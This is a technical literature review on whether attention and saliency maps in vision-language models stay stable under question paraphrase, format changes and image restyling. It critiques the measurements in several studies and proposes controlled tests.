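Maps clearly move when a question changes format, for instance from open-ended to yes/no. The evidence on paraphrases that keep the format is much more limited, with some early work on older models and a few indirect measurements on newer ones.

### The first examples

Shah and colleagues published some of the earliest examples in 2019, along with their VQA-Rephrasings dataset. They looked at Pythia, a model whose developers had won the 2018 VQA Challenge with an ensemble of several copies. An object detector first proposes regions of the image, such as a box around a person or a chair, and Pythia spreads its attention over those regions rather than over a grid. The map is therefore a set of brighter and dimmer boxes.

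One figure shows Pythia's attention for four wordings of the same question. For some wordings, the attention missed the relevant regions and the model answered incorrectly. An appendix adds more pairs of wordings, including some that differed very slightly but got completely different answers. Each example also shows attention maps from the same model after extra training for consistency, and these maps mostly stayed in place when the wording changed.

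The pictures illustrate a training method, and the paper gives no aggregate measure of how much the maps changed. Pythia's attention may therefore have shifted for half of the 40,504 questions or for very few. The answers were unstable, since Pythia got all four wordings right for only 39.49% of the questions, but we can't tell how many of the failures involved a shifted map. An answer can be wrong even if the map stays the same. Pythia had no component for counting and did badly on counting questions even after the extra training, so a wrong count is weak evidence of where its attention was.

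*IQ-VQA* (2020) compared training methods using the mean Euclidean distance between the attention weights for an original question and those for its rewording. This distance can show which of two models has steadier maps, but to show that either model's maps are stable, it must be compared with the distance for unrelated questions.

### What happens when the format changes

Fan and colleagues ran a much larger study on a current type of model. They took 10,000 questions from GQA, a dataset of everyday photographs with boxes around the objects, and 300 from V\*, a set of high-resolution photographs in which the target is usually small. They used GPT-5.1 to help put each question into three formats, for a total of 30,900 questions. One of their examples is a question about what material a chair is made of. The yes/no version is "Is the chair made of leather?", and the multiple-choice version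 offers leather, fabric, wood and plastic.

They ran these questions through Qwen2.5-VL-7B and used attention rollout to trace the generated answer back to the image tokens.

| Measure | Open-ended | Yes/no | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box attention on GQA | 19% | about 12% | about 13% |
| Box attention on V\* | reference | roughly half | roughly half |
| Total attention on the image | reference | lower | lower |
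| Attention on sinks | reference | higher | higher |
| Entropy of the map | reference | higher | higher |

On GQA, the relevant object lost about a third of its attention when the question offered a candidate answer or a list of options. On V\*, where the target is harder to find, it lost about half.

Part of this loss may be a side effect of the sinks. Total attention is fixed, so if a sink outside the box receives more, the box receives less, even when the rest of the map keeps its shape. But more attention on a few sinks would normally concentrate the map and lower its entropy. The entropy rose instead, which suggests that attention also spread over the background. A cleaner test would remove the sink tokens, rescale the remaining attention and compare the maps again.

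The percentages are hard to judge without knowing how much of the image the boxes cover. If they cover 12% on average, a completely even map would also score 12%, so that score would mean the model has lost all preference for the object. If they cover 3%, the same score would mean the object still gets four times the attention an even map would give it. Dividing by the size of the box, as Qi and colleagues do, would settle this. Fan and colleagues also don't say whether the 19% is a share of the attention on the image or of all attention. If it is a share of all attention, some of the drop would just reflect the drop in total attention on the image.

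These are averages over many questions, so they can understate how much individual maps move. If attention shifted onto the object for one question and off it for another, the two changes would cancel.

Changing the format can't have altered the image tokens, because the image comes before the question in these models. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) confirms this by comparing image-token vectors for two different questions. Their cosine similarity was 1.000 at every layer with the image first, but fell as low as 0.825 with the question first. The drop in box attention therefore comes from how later tokens attend to unchanged image tokens, which fits the finding that the three formats differed only in the middle layers, around 12 to 22.

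If a model receives the question before the image, rewording the question also changes the image tokens. In *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, those changes were spread across the image rather than concentrated on the object the question asked about. A Grad-CAM map of the answer was also brightest on background and border patches. When the question comes first, a map that moves off the object might therefore reflect the mapping method more than the model's behavior.

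### Do other models behave the same way?

In their supplement, Fan and colleagues repeat the box-attention analysis for Gemma 3, GLM-4.1V, LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 and Qwen3-VL. Open-ended questions again lead to more attention on the target than the other two formats do.

Total attention on the image is less consistent. With Gemma 3, a yes/no question could draw more attention to the image than its open-ended version on both datasets. These formats reduced attention to the relevant object in every model tested, but they didn't always reduce attention to the image as a whole. The object result is the important one for map stability, because total attention on the image can fall without the map moving.

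Fan and colleagues also tested which part of the prompt is responsible. A prompt usually contains a question and an instruction, such as "Answer with Yes or No". They varied the question while keeping the instruction fixed, then did the reverse, and measured the spread of box attention and total attention with the coefficient of quartile variation. Changing the question produced about three times as much variation as changing the instruction.

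The questions in this comparison differed in form, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of paraphrase. In the paper's example pair, "How many dogs are there?" requires finding every dog in the picture, while one dog is enough to answer "Is there a dog?", so there is good reason to expect the map to change. The comparison suggests that the movement comes mostly from the question and to a smaller extent from the instruction to answer in one word. A third condition, with several wordings of an open-ended question and the same instruction each time, would have measured the effect of plain paraphrase, but the paper doesn't include one.

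### Are the reframed questions equivalent?

The result depends on how far the three formats ask for the same thing. They mostly ask about the same object, since human raters found the target unchanged in more than 95% of the sampled conversions to yes/no. But the raters didn't check the target in conversions to multiple choice or from yes/no to open-ended. For those, they judged whether the answer was correct and, for multiple choice, whether only one option fitted.

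Two questions can ask about the same object without asking for the same information. If we know the chair is red, we can answer "Is the chair blue?", but the answer "no" doesn't tell us that the chair is red. The two-way entailment check that Sadanandan and Behzadan applied to their medical paraphrases would reject this pair.

We can measure the difference in bits, a unit based on how many equally likely possibilities an answer rules out. If the chair could be any of eleven colours, naming the right one takes $\log_2 11 \approx 3.5$ bits. Choosing among four options takes at most 2 bits, and answering yes or no takes at most 1. A model that only has to confirm or reject one colour could therefore need less information from the image, and a map with less attention on the chair might be appropriate.

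The way GPT-5.1 wrote the questions probably widens this gap. For yes/no questions with the answer "no", the prompt specified a clearly wrong candidate and ruled out near misses. For multiple choice, it specified three "easy" wrong options. Telling a red chair from a blue one takes much less visual detail than telling it from a maroon one.

Some questions also don't fit their labels. One of the "open-ended" examples in the supplement is "Is the black umbrella closed or is it open?", which supplies both possible answers. If many others are like it, the true difference between open-ended questions and the other formats is larger than the measured one.

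However, the model's mistakes are hard to explain if the new formats are simply easier. A model that answers "leather" to an open-ended question should also answer "yes" when asked whether the chair is made of leather. Yet on GQA, Qwen2.5-VL, Gemma 3 and GLM-4.1V each failed at least one of the other two formats for more than 15% of the questions they had answered correctly in open-ended form. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the rate was as high as 38% on some tasks in SeedBench, another set of image questions, and the worst tasks included counting and spatial relations. Fan and colleagues take this as a sign that the format harms performance, and report that steering attention back towards the open-ended pattern recovers some accuracy.

 

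The same rewriting method produced some faulty questions, which may account for part of the 15%. The raters accepted the answer in 96.5% of sampled conversions from open-ended to yes/no and in 94.8% of those to multiple choice. At worst, then, almost 9% of the questions have at least one faulty version, and a model that interprets the image correctly would be marked wrong on most of those. The 15% also counts only failures that follow a correct open-ended answer, so it doesn't measure how often a model gets the yes/no version right after failing the open-ended one.

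Both explanations are probably partly true. The constrained formats need less information, which would justify some of the drop in box attention, but they also come with errors that a lighter workload doesn't explain. The published averages don't separate the two effects. They also don't settle the question for plain paraphrase, which names no candidate answer, supplies no options and needs exactly as much information as the original. A paraphrase presumably moves the map less than a change of format does, but these measurements don't show how much less.

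### Scores that stay put under paraphrase

Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) test paraphrase more directly in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, though they don't use maps. They showed VLMs edited pictures such as a blue banana, where the image supports the answer "blue" and general knowledge supports "yellow". They then tracked how the two answers competed across the model's layers.

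The method is called the logit lens. It takes the hidden state $h^{(\ell)}$ at the last position of the prompt in layer $\ell$ and treats it as though it were the output of the final layer:

$$s^{(\ell)}(t) = \mathrm{LN}\left(h^{(\ell)}\right) \cdot W[t]$$

LN is the model's final normalisation step and $W[t]$ is the output vector for token $t$, so $s^{(\ell)}(t)$ is the score the token would get if the model stopped at layer $\ell$. Each answer's score is the highest among six written forms, such as "blue" and "Blue". This gives one curve across layers for "blue" and one for "yellow", and the model's choice is the answer with the higher score in the last layer.

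The paraphrase test used eight phrasings, including "What color is the banana?", "Identify the color of the banana." and "The banana in this image is what color?", on each of 100 images for each of three models. The curves for different phrasings correlated at 0.958 for LLaVA-v1.5, 0.961 for LLaVA-Next and 0.954 for InternVL2. On average, a rewording had the same winner as the original question 93.9% of the time, and all eight phrasings agreed for 81.7% of the images.

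The changes of winner cluster on a minority of images, perhaps those where "blue" and "yellow" were already almost tied. If each of the seven rewordings had an independent 6.1% chance of changing the winner, about 36% of the images would have at least one change, but only 18.3% did.

These results don't show where in the image the model found its evidence. The curves contain two numbers per layer and no locations, so a model could produce identical curves while reading the colour from the middle of the banana for one phrasing and from its tip for another. The correlations also lack a baseline. Scores for plausible answers tend to rise through the layers whatever the picture shows, and two rising curves will correlate strongly. Correlations between curves for different images would show how much of the 0.95 comes from this shared shape, but the paper doesn't give them. The agreement on the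 winning answer is easier to interpret. It supports the modest conclusion that, for simple colour questions, these three models usually settle on the same answer under any of the eight phrasings.

Larger models were not always more stable. Qwen2-VL-72B agreed with its baseline answer 93% of the time, but InternVL2-26B did so only 80% of the time. Two phrasings caused most of InternVL2-26B's disagreement, "Can you tell me the color of the banana?" and "Describe the color of the banana in the image." The model favored the image-based answer for only 55–57% of the pictures under these two, and for more than 76% under the others. This may have little to do with vision. A reply to "Can you tell me…?" naturally begins with "yes", and a description might well begin with "the". The score for "blue" as the first word is then a poor guide to the model's eventual answer. Those two phrasings are doubtful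 paraphrases under the definition used here, which requires the same form of answer.

In the same paper, Nooralahzadeh and colleagues changed "Which is bigger?" to "Which is smaller?", and agreement fell to 48–54%. They suspect that the models match keywords instead of comparing the objects. That may be right, but the new question has the opposite answer, so this tests whether the models notice a change in meaning, not whether they are stable under paraphrase.

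### The route that visual information takes

In *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026) distinguish two routes by which a model uses the image. On the direct route, visual information moves straight from the image tokens to the last position of the prompt. On the text-mediated route, it moves first to the words of the question and from there to the last position.

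To find out which route a model uses, they run the same question on two images with different answers, such as a picture of a dog and a picture of a cat. They then copy the hidden states of one group of tokens from the cat run into the dog run at a chosen layer and let the model finish. They measure the effect on the probability of the answer "cat". With $p_{\text{dog}}$ and $p_{\text{cat}}$ for that probability in the two unaltered runs, and $p_{\text{copy}}$ for its value after the copying, the score is

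$$\text{restoration} = \frac{p_{\text{copy}} - p_{\text{dog}}}{p_{\text{cat}} - p_{\text{dog}}}$$

A score of 1 means the copied states made the model answer "cat" with its usual confidence, and 0 means they had no effect. If copying the image tokens works in a late layer and copying the question's words doesn't, the model is using the direct route.

When asked an open-ended question, Qwen3-VL-4B recognised objects by the direct route, and copying the words of the question had no effect at any layer. When the prompt listed the possible answers, the words of the question began to carry visual information too. Difficulty doesn't explain the change, since accuracy on natural photographs was 97.9% without the list and 100% with it. For questions about spatial relations, the model used the text-mediated route with or without the list. Paraphrases that kept the same task and answer format did not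 change the route.

A raw attention map taken from the last position shows only what that position reads directly from the image. If adding answer options sends the image information through the words of the question, the map can fade or shift even though the answer still depends on the same object. Attention rollout follows both routes, so the results of Fan and colleagues are less exposed to this problem. A change of route could still change the rollout map, however, because the words of the question may spread their attention over the image differently from the last position.

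For paraphrases, the finding is partly reassuring because it removes one reason for a map to move, but it doesn't show that the map stays still. Salazar and colleagues copy all the image tokens at once, so their method can't distinguish between the model's use of the chair and its use of the table. Their tests also cover only three kinds of question, each with a one-word answer.

### The missing comparison

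A search of recent preprints found no study that compares maps across plain paraphrases in a current VLM, though one may exist outside the places searched. In the closest work, Sadanandan and Behzadan found that box attention in their medical data was lower for questions whose answers flipped, but they compared groups of questions rather than the maps for two wordings of the same question.

Other studies measure only the answers. *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (2025) collects a model's answers to many altered versions of a question and calculates their entropy. A question counts as stable if the entropy is zero, meaning that every version got the same answer. As with flip rates, the map could change completely without affecting the result.

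The benchmark in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (Singla, Garg and colleagues, 2026) is a poor test of whether maps stay stable under rephrasing, although the paper describes it as controlling for phrasing. It adds four new questions for each of 540 images, which are deliberately harder than the originals and often ask about something else. On a scale from 1 to 5, an AI judge rated their similarity to the originals between 1.31 and 3.16 on average. Accuracy fell sharply on the new questions. Qwen3.5-9B, for example, went from 69.3% on the original questions to 42.0% on the hardest set. Because the questions differ so much, a map should usually change from one to another, and such a change wouldn't show that the map is unstable under rephrasing.

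The missing experiment would take 2,700 runs (eight wordings of 300 questions, plus one unrelated question about each image), less than a tenth of what Fan and colleagues needed for their three formats. If box attention stayed close to its open-ended level for all eight wordings and dropped only for the unrelated question, the fall from 19% to 12% would be due to the format or to the smaller amount of information it asks for. If the eight wordings differed from each other as much as the three formats do, the format effect would need no separate explanation, and a map from any single wording would be a poor guide to where the model attends.

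## Do maps move when the image changes style?

Most of the evidence on restyled images is about the models' answers. Some related work is about their internal vectors, and very little is about maps. An answer can stay the same while the vectors behind it change. Neither an answer nor a single vector shows which part of the image the model used, so results about either are only weak evidence about maps.

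### Answers to restyled images

In *MM-R3*, Chou, Chandhok and colleagues (2024) tested restyling directly. They ran 600 photographs of outdoor landmarks and 732 of indoor scenes through a style-transfer network, which repaints one picture in the style of another. Each photograph got four new versions, three painterly (Candy, Mosaic and Udnie) and one greyscale. They then asked nine models to describe the place in each picture in two sentences.

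A description counted as accurate if it contained the scene's label from the original dataset. To measure consistency, Chou and colleagues converted the descriptions into vectors with a sentence-embedding model and compared the four descriptions of each scene in pairs, counting a pair as consistent if its cosine similarity was above 0.7. They also asked each model the same question four times about an unchanged picture, to see how much its descriptions varied anyway.

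| Model | Accuracy on restyled images | Consistency across styles | Consistency across repeat runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 8.3% | 23.1% | 77.3% |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 9.0% | 26.3% | 53.5% |
| BLIP-2 | 13.0% | 38.4% | 100% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 10.5% | 50.1% | 100% |
| GPT-4V | 9.7% | 52.6% | 97.7% |
| MoE-LLaVA | 12.9% | 70.3% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4o | 16.3% | 79.6% | 96.7% |

BLIP-2 had the highest accuracy of the open models, but that was only 13.0%, barely ahead of MoE-LLaVA, and two other models were even less consistent. Chou and colleagues therefore overstate the contrast when they single out BLIP-2 as accurate but exceptionally inconsistent. Comparing it with MoE-LLaVA is more useful and shows that accuracy doesn't determine consistency, because the two models were almost equally accurate but their consistency differed by 32 points.

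The ranking also depends on the sampling temperature, which controls how random each word choice is. The 26.3% for mPLUG-Owl2 matches its score at a temperature of 0.7. At 0.2 it scored 46.1%, which would put it ahead of BLIP-2. In repeat runs on an unchanged picture, GPT-4V and GPT-4o were both almost perfectly consistent, so their drops to 52.6% and 79.6%, respectively, are mostly an effect of the restyling.

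A bigger problem is that the correct description of an image can change with its style. In one published example, a picture of the inside of a bus, Qwen-VL-Chat mentioned red seats in the Candy version and blue and grey seats in the Udnie version. It described the Mosaic version as "A stained glass window showing a car with seats for five people." Only one of the six pairs of descriptions counted as consistent. The stained glass window is an understandable mistake about the scene. The colours may be correct, though, because the styles repaint the seats, so a model that describes each picture correctly will give different descriptions.

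Some of the pictures had also lost their original content. People checked a sample of 300 and found that 86% still meant the same as the original. If the remaining 14% reflects the error rate across the whole set, between 14% and 28% of all pairs include at least one faulty picture, depending on how often the faults fall in the same scenes. Such pairs could explain all of GPT-4o's shortfall of about 20 points, but not all of Qwen-VL-Chat's shortfall of 77 points.

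All nine models were most accurate on the greyscale pictures, which change the original least, and eight of the nine were least accurate on the mosaics. Qwen-VL-Chat's accuracy fell from 14.7% on greyscale to 3.5% on mosaics. BLIP-2's consistency was 22.3% when Chou and colleagues shrank the photographs to 224 by 224 pixels before restyling them, compared with 48.2% at 1024 by 1024. The strokes of a style cover more of the scene when the picture is small, so the restyled version keeps less detail. A low consistency score can therefore reflect a badly restyled picture as much as a weakness in the model.

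All nine models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores say little about current ones.

### Answers after other visual changes

Two later studies changed images in ways that are easier to control than style. Schmalfuss, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *PARC*, blurred images, brightened them or rotated them by 90 degrees, and also reworded the questions. They ran 22 models on seven multiple-choice datasets and measured how often the answer stayed the same. Random answers also agree some of the time, so they rescaled the agreement $s$ by the agreement expected from random answers:

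$$s_{\text{calibrated}} = \frac{s - s_{\text{random}}}{1 - s_{\text{random}}}$$

A score of 1 means the answer never changed, and 0 means it agreed with the original no more often than chance. On a question with two options, where random answers agree half the time, a score of 0.63 means the answer stayed the same in 81.5% of cases.

| Change | Calibrated consistency |
|---|---|
| Blurred image | 0.79 |
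| Image rotated by 90 degrees | 0.67 |
| Brightened image | 0.63 |
| Question turned into an instruction | 0.78 |
| Shorter question | 0.73 |
| Longer question | 0.63 |

The visual changes and the rewordings cover almost the same range. Brightening is closer to restyling than rotation is, because it changes how the picture looks without moving anything in it. It disturbed the answers more than blur or rotation did, which is a little surprising for such a simple change, although strong brightening can wash out detail.

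*Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* uses much smaller changes. It tests 27 altered versions of each image, with changes including shifts of up to 16 pixels, slight cropping, scaling to 90% and rotation by 30 degrees. In one example, moving a picture two pixels to the left changes Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answer about whether it shows two monarch butterflies from yes to no. On NaturalBench, a set of deliberately tricky questions about ordinary photographs, a single alteration changed this model's answer only 7% of the time, but 36% of the images had at least one version with a changed answer.

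If the changes had occurred independently, each with a 7% chance, they would have affected about 86% of the images, so they must cluster on a minority where the model is unstable.

GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash were no more stable. Small sideways shifts changed at least one answer for 19% of the images with GPT-4o and 17% with Gemini. Across all alterations, GPT-4o changed at least one answer for 93% of the images, almost entirely because of versions with red text across the picture, such as an instruction to answer "No". These versions test whether a model follows text in an image rather than whether it still recognizes the scene.

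These alterations show that a model's answer can change even when the visual evidence is almost identical, though none of them changes the image's style. A changed answer after restyling therefore needn't mean that the style caused it. A fair comparison would include a slightly shifted or blurred copy of the original photograph, to measure how many answers change without any restyling.

### Internal vectors

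*Same Answer, Different Representations* (Wani, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens inside the model when images are shifted, cropped, scaled, rotated or overlaid with text, but it does not test changes of style. Most of its results are for Qwen3-VL-2B on SEED-Bench, with four random sets of 3,500 images.

Their findings about answers resemble those just described. For 37.6% of the images, at least one altered version changed the answer. Overlays that named an answer changed the model's answer 19.2% of the time, compared with 6.4% for overlays of random characters and 4.3% for empty boxes. Most of the effect therefore comes from the meaning of the text, and little comes from hiding part of the picture.

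Wani and colleagues took the hidden state in the last layer of the language model, both just before the answer and averaged over the words of the answer. They measured the cosine distance between the vectors for the original image and its altered version. They also measured this distance between unrelated images, which many stability studies don't do.

| Change | Average distance, as a share of the distance between unrelated images |
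|---|---|
| Shift | 4.1% |
| Padding or cropping | 4.6% |
| Scaling | 4.8% |
| Scaling with padding | 5.7% |
| Rotation | 8.8% |
| Text overlay | 77.7% |

The overlays moved the vectors most of the way to where an unrelated image would put them, but about four in five overlays left the answer unchanged. Wani and colleagues conclude that a model's internal representation can change a lot even when its answer stays the same.

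That is probably right, but the 77.7% overstates the case. It comes from vectors averaged over a freely written answer, so a change in the answer's wording is enough to change the vector. The standard deviation (88.6 points) is also larger than the average, so a minority of images with enormous changes could account for much of that average. Vectors taken just before the answer don't depend on its wording. With an open-ended prompt, their cosine similarity to the original was 0.866 for overlays, 0.963 for rotation and 0.989 for shifts. The order is the same, and the change for overlays is still clear.

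The shifts and rotations show the opposite pattern. They moved the vectors by less than a tenth of the distance between unrelated images, but still changed 6% to 12% of the answers. A small change in the vectors is enough to change the answer when two answers are nearly tied.

Larger models were not more consistent in this study. The share of images with at least one changed answer rose from 37.6% for Qwen3-VL-2B to 47.6% for the 4B version, and from 47.1% for Gemma 3 4B to 67.1% for Gemma 3 12B. Schmalfuss and colleagues found that larger models within a family were more consistent. However, their average for each model includes questions with an added "not", where the answer *should* change and a more capable model has an advantage, so the two results may not conflict.

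None of these distances is a measurement of a map. A vector from the last layer summarises everything the model has taken from the image and the question, and has no locations in it. Wani and colleagues come closer to the layout of the image with a second measure, which compares every image token $\mathbf{z}$ with its neighbours on the grid:

$$E = \sum_{\text{neighbours } i,j} \lVert \mathbf{z}_i - \mathbf{z}_j \rVert^2$$

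$E$ is high when neighbouring tokens differ a lot. Rotation lowered it the most, and $E$ tended to change more when an alteration changed the answer. These changes show that the image tokens are reorganised, but not which tokens the answer depended on. The paper leaves the analysis of attention maps to future work.

### Maps under pixel noise

Calixto (2025) compared saliency maps for CLIP in *Quantifying Explanation Sensitivity in CLIP*, an undergraduate thesis from the Federal University of Pernambuco in Brazil. CLIP is a VLM that scores how well an image matches a caption and produces no text. Its saliency maps show which regions of the image contributed to that score. Calixto used nine methods to make maps for 5,285 photographs, before and after altering the photographs.

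The alteration is pixel noise, aimed at the matching score. Calixto adapted the fast gradient sign method, which moves every pixel by a fixed amount $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction changes the score. With $s(x,t)$ for the match between image $x$ and caption $t$, the altered image is

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x\, s(x,t)\right)$$

The plus sign means the noise makes the image match its caption *better*, so it shouldn't change what CLIP identifies in the picture. The four noise levels ranged from 4 to 32 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255. All objects stay where they were, and the colours change only slightly.

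| Method | Spearman correlation at the lowest noise level | At the highest |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.655 | 0.615 |
| CLIP Surgery | 0.636 | 0.588 |
| M2IB | 0.605 | 0.538 |

Grad-ECLIP and CLIP Surgery, both designed for CLIP, gave the steadiest maps. Grad-ECLIP uses gradients of the matching score, and CLIP Surgery changes how attention is computed when the map is made. According to the thesis, RISE and raw self-attention are the unstable methods, but by Spearman correlation self-attention falls in the middle group with Grad-CAM and attention rollout.

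The lowest noise level reduced the correlation for Grad-ECLIP from 1 to 0.655, but an eightfold increase in noise reduced it by only another 0.04. One possible reason is that Spearman correlation is sensitive to faint background cells, which may change order under almost any noise. If so, the maps could still look much the same to a person. For RISE, the random masks are another likely cause.

These results don't transfer easily to restyling. The noise is small but aimed at the score that the map explains, while restyling an image as a painting changes it far more without targeting that score, so the methods might rank differently for paintings. CLIP also doesn't answer questions, so the maps reflect a match with a caption, not the evidence for an answer. The thesis does show that the choice of method alone can change how stable a map appears, which a study of restyling would have to take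 into account.

### Why restyling is harder to test than rewording

Restyling changes the image itself, and people can't be relied on to agree about whether the original and restyled versions show the same thing. Effects of paraphrasing are easier to interpret because the image stays the same and two people can usually agree on whether two questions have the same meaning.

A new style can remove the evidence needed to answer the question. In the human checks by Chou and colleagues, 86% of the restyled images kept their meaning, compared with 93% of the rephrased questions. Those images showed whole places, which are hard to lose completely, so a small detail would probably be lost more often. Whether a style removes the evidence also depends on the question, as with the pencil sketch of the red chair.

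Outlines can shift too. Suppose the painted version of a photograph moves everything 14 pixels to the right, which is half the width of the model's 28-pixel image tokens. A box drawn on the original photograph then misses 5% of a chair 280 pixels wide and a quarter of a mug 56 pixels wide. If the attention is spread evenly over the mug, the measured box attention drops by a quarter even though the map has shifted exactly as far as the mug.

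A new style also changes what stands out. A dull wall in a photograph can become bright swirls in a painting. Yao and colleagues observed that existing style-transfer methods treat all regions alike and can shift attention away from where it was in the photograph. Their method uses a network trained to rebuild images, both to find the important regions and to produce the stylised picture. It keeps the finest detail in those regions and paints the rest with broader strokes. This could produce better pictures for a stability test, but the method protects the regions that matter for rebuilding the picture, which may not include the mug in the question.

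If the map does move, it is also hard to say where the change began. Unlike rewording the question, restyling the image alters the image tokens, so the vision encoder, the connecting network and the language model could all have contributed. The mapping method may behave differently too. For example, a grey square used to hide part of the image stands out in a colour photograph but could look like part of a wall in a greyscale one.

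### How to test restyling

A sound test begins with photographs that already have object masks, which trace the outline of each object pixel by pixel. Masks are better than boxes because a box around a chair includes much of the floor between its legs. Each photograph needs one question about an object's shape and one about its texture, such as "How many legs does the chair have?" and "Is the seat woven or smooth?" A question about colour would also be useful.

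The styles should remove different features of the image. Greyscale removes colour and keeps texture, while a plain line drawing removes both and keeps the outlines. Knowing what each style removes lets researchers predict the result for each combination before they compute any maps.

| Question | Greyscale version | Line drawing |
|---|---|---|
| How many legs does the chair have? | Map should stay on the chair | Map should stay on the chair |
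| Is the seat woven or smooth? | Map should stay on the seat | No correct region |
| What colour is the chair? | No correct region | No correct region |

The restyled picture must have the same pixel dimensions as the photograph, and the restyling should happen at high resolution, because Chou and colleagues lost a lot of detail at 224 pixels. The researcher then copies the mask onto the new picture. To check that the mask still fits, someone who hasn't seen the photograph traces the object in the restyled version, and the researcher compares the two outlines. If they overlap poorly, the researcher should replace the old outline with the new one or leave the picture out.

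Next, people who have seen only the restyled picture answer the questions, with "can't tell" as an option. Their answers determine which cell of the table the picture belongs in. If a drawing shows the weave of the seat with fine lines, for example, the texture question still has a correct region. Pictures that people can't answer from are still useful, but they belong in a separate group, because there is no reason to expect the map to stay in place when the evidence is gone.

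As with paraphrases, the maps need to be computed with the same method, layer and text position for every version of the image, and gradient maps should be computed for the same answer word. One can then compare the share of each map that falls inside the mask, divided by the mask's size in case the outline has changed.

The controls for paraphrases, a question about another object and the same question about a different scene, also apply here. The different scene should be in the same style, to show how much the style alone attracts the map, for instance to thick brushstrokes near the edge. Running the photograph through the style-transfer network with itself as the style also helps, because it barely changes how the picture looks. If the map still moves, the cause is the processing and not the style.

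The texture question is the most revealing part of the test. Suppose the map for the shape question stays on the chair in both versions. If a masking map for the texture question stays on the seat in greyscale and fades in the line drawing, it changes with the visible texture. If it stays just as bright in the drawing, which has no texture, the answer still depends on the seat for some other reason, perhaps because the model infers the material from the type of chair. An attention map that stays bright there is harder to interpret, because the model may have to attend to the seat to detect that the texture is missing.

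If the map for the shape question also moves, the model's accuracy on that question helps explain why. If the model can no longer count the legs, it probably has trouble reading the drawing. If it still counts them correctly, either it detects the legs in a way the map doesn't show, or it assumes there are four because most chairs have four. Including a few three-legged stools among the photographs would help distinguish these two explanations.

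## Does a stable map show what the answer depended on?

If a map keeps highlighting the chair through every rewording of a question, either the answer depends on the chair each time or the map hardly responds to the question at all.

Two kinds of test can help show whether a stable map marks what the answer depended on. One is to ask a different question about the same image and see whether the map changes. The other is to remove the region the map marks and see whether the answer changes. Raw attention maps from some recent models have done badly on both tests, although a few studies report better results.

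### Attention sinks

Attention sinks are one reason a map can look the same for every question. The usual explanation is that the softmax makes a head's weights add up to one even when no token is relevant to that head. Suppose one head mainly picks up printed text, and the photograph of the red chair contains none. The weight still has to go somewhere, and it tends to go to a token whose key matches almost any query. If that token's value vector is close to zero, the weight adds almost nothing to the head's output, so the token looks very bright on an attention map but has almost no effect on the answer.

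When the image comes before the question, the keys of the image tokens are the same for every question. A patch of bare wall whose key matches most queries will therefore be bright in the attention map whether we ask about the chair or the window, and however we phrase the question.

In *SAGE*, Song and Yoo (2026) looked for this pattern layer by layer. One of their pictures contains a menu board and a wall clock. They asked a VLM for the price of an espresso, then for the time, then for a description of the scene. In the early and final layers, the brightest places were almost the same for all three prompts. In the middle layers, attention moved to the menu board for the price prompt, moved to the clock for the time prompt, and spread out for the description prompt.

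To measure this over many images, Song and Yoo took the 5% of image tokens with the most attention under each prompt and calculated the top-k overlap between prompts about the same image. Two random sets that each contain a share $b$ of the tokens overlap at about $b/(2-b)$, or 0.026 when $b$ is 5%. They found high overlap in the early and late layers and lower overlap in between, but they show the values only in a graph.

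The layers "in between" cover a wide range. In LLaVA-1.5, the overlap was lowest at layer 24. The 7B version has 32 layers, so layer 24 is about three quarters of the way up, near the top of the range where Fan and colleagues saw question formats diverge in a different model. Song and Yoo don't explain why the early and late layers develop these fixed bright spots while other layers keep responding to the prompt.

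High overlap doesn't prove that the shared tokens are useless. The sets contain the brightest tokens, whether or not they are relevant. If a photograph shows one large chair and little else, three questions about it could properly share the same tokens. The measure shows that attention doesn't respond to the question, which is only half of the definition of a sink.

Song and Yoo support it with a second measurement. They stack the attention scores for all prompts and generated tokens into one matrix, before the softmax, and calculate how much of it a single repeated pattern can account for:

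$$\rho_1 = \frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}$$

The $\sigma_j$ are the matrix's singular values, largest first. If every prompt produced the same pattern of scores, $\rho_1$ would be 1. Across the layers of LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL, $\rho_1$ correlated with the overlap at between 0.886 and 0.942. However, adding the same constant to every image token's score can push $\rho_1$ towards 1 without changing the relative brightness of the map, so the overlap is more direct evidence.

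In a paraphrase test, therefore, the layers with the steadiest maps are likely to be the ones where steadiness is least informative. A map averaged over all layers mixes them with layers that do respond to the question, so it can look stable mostly because of those that don't.

### Two questions, almost the same map

*Pixel Decodability Is Not a Compression Signal* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a study of memory use, provides the clearest numbers on how little some attention maps depend on the question. While a VLM generates text, it caches the keys and values of all earlier tokens. To save memory, many systems discard, or evict, the image tokens that receive the least attention. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues tested whether attention and other signals identify the tokens the model needs.

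Zhou and colleagues used TextVQA, a set of questions about text in photographs, and two models. Gemma-4-12B takes pixels directly into the language model, while InternVL3.5-8B has a separate vision encoder. In an appendix, they examined the 34 photographs in their test set that came with exactly two questions. For each question, they averaged the attention from the question's words to each image token over all heads of layers 5, 11 and 17. Then they compared the most-attended tokens under the two questions.

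| Tokens compared | Gemma-4-12B | InternVL3.5-8B | Two random sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top quarter | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.14 |
| Top half | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.33 |
| Top three quarters | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.60 |

InternVL has 256 image tokens, so the top quarter is 64 tokens. An overlap of 0.74 means about 54 of the 64 were the same for both questions, whereas two random sets would share 16 on average. Yet the two questions had different correct answers for 88% of the photographs, taking the annotators' most common response as correct.

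Zhou and colleagues tested whether sinks, the positions that tend to rank high whatever the image, explain the overlap. They removed up to a fifth of all positions on this basis, and InternVL's overlap for the top quarter fell only from 0.745 to 0.728. Most of the shared attention therefore depends on the image, and some parts of a photograph attract attention for any question about it.

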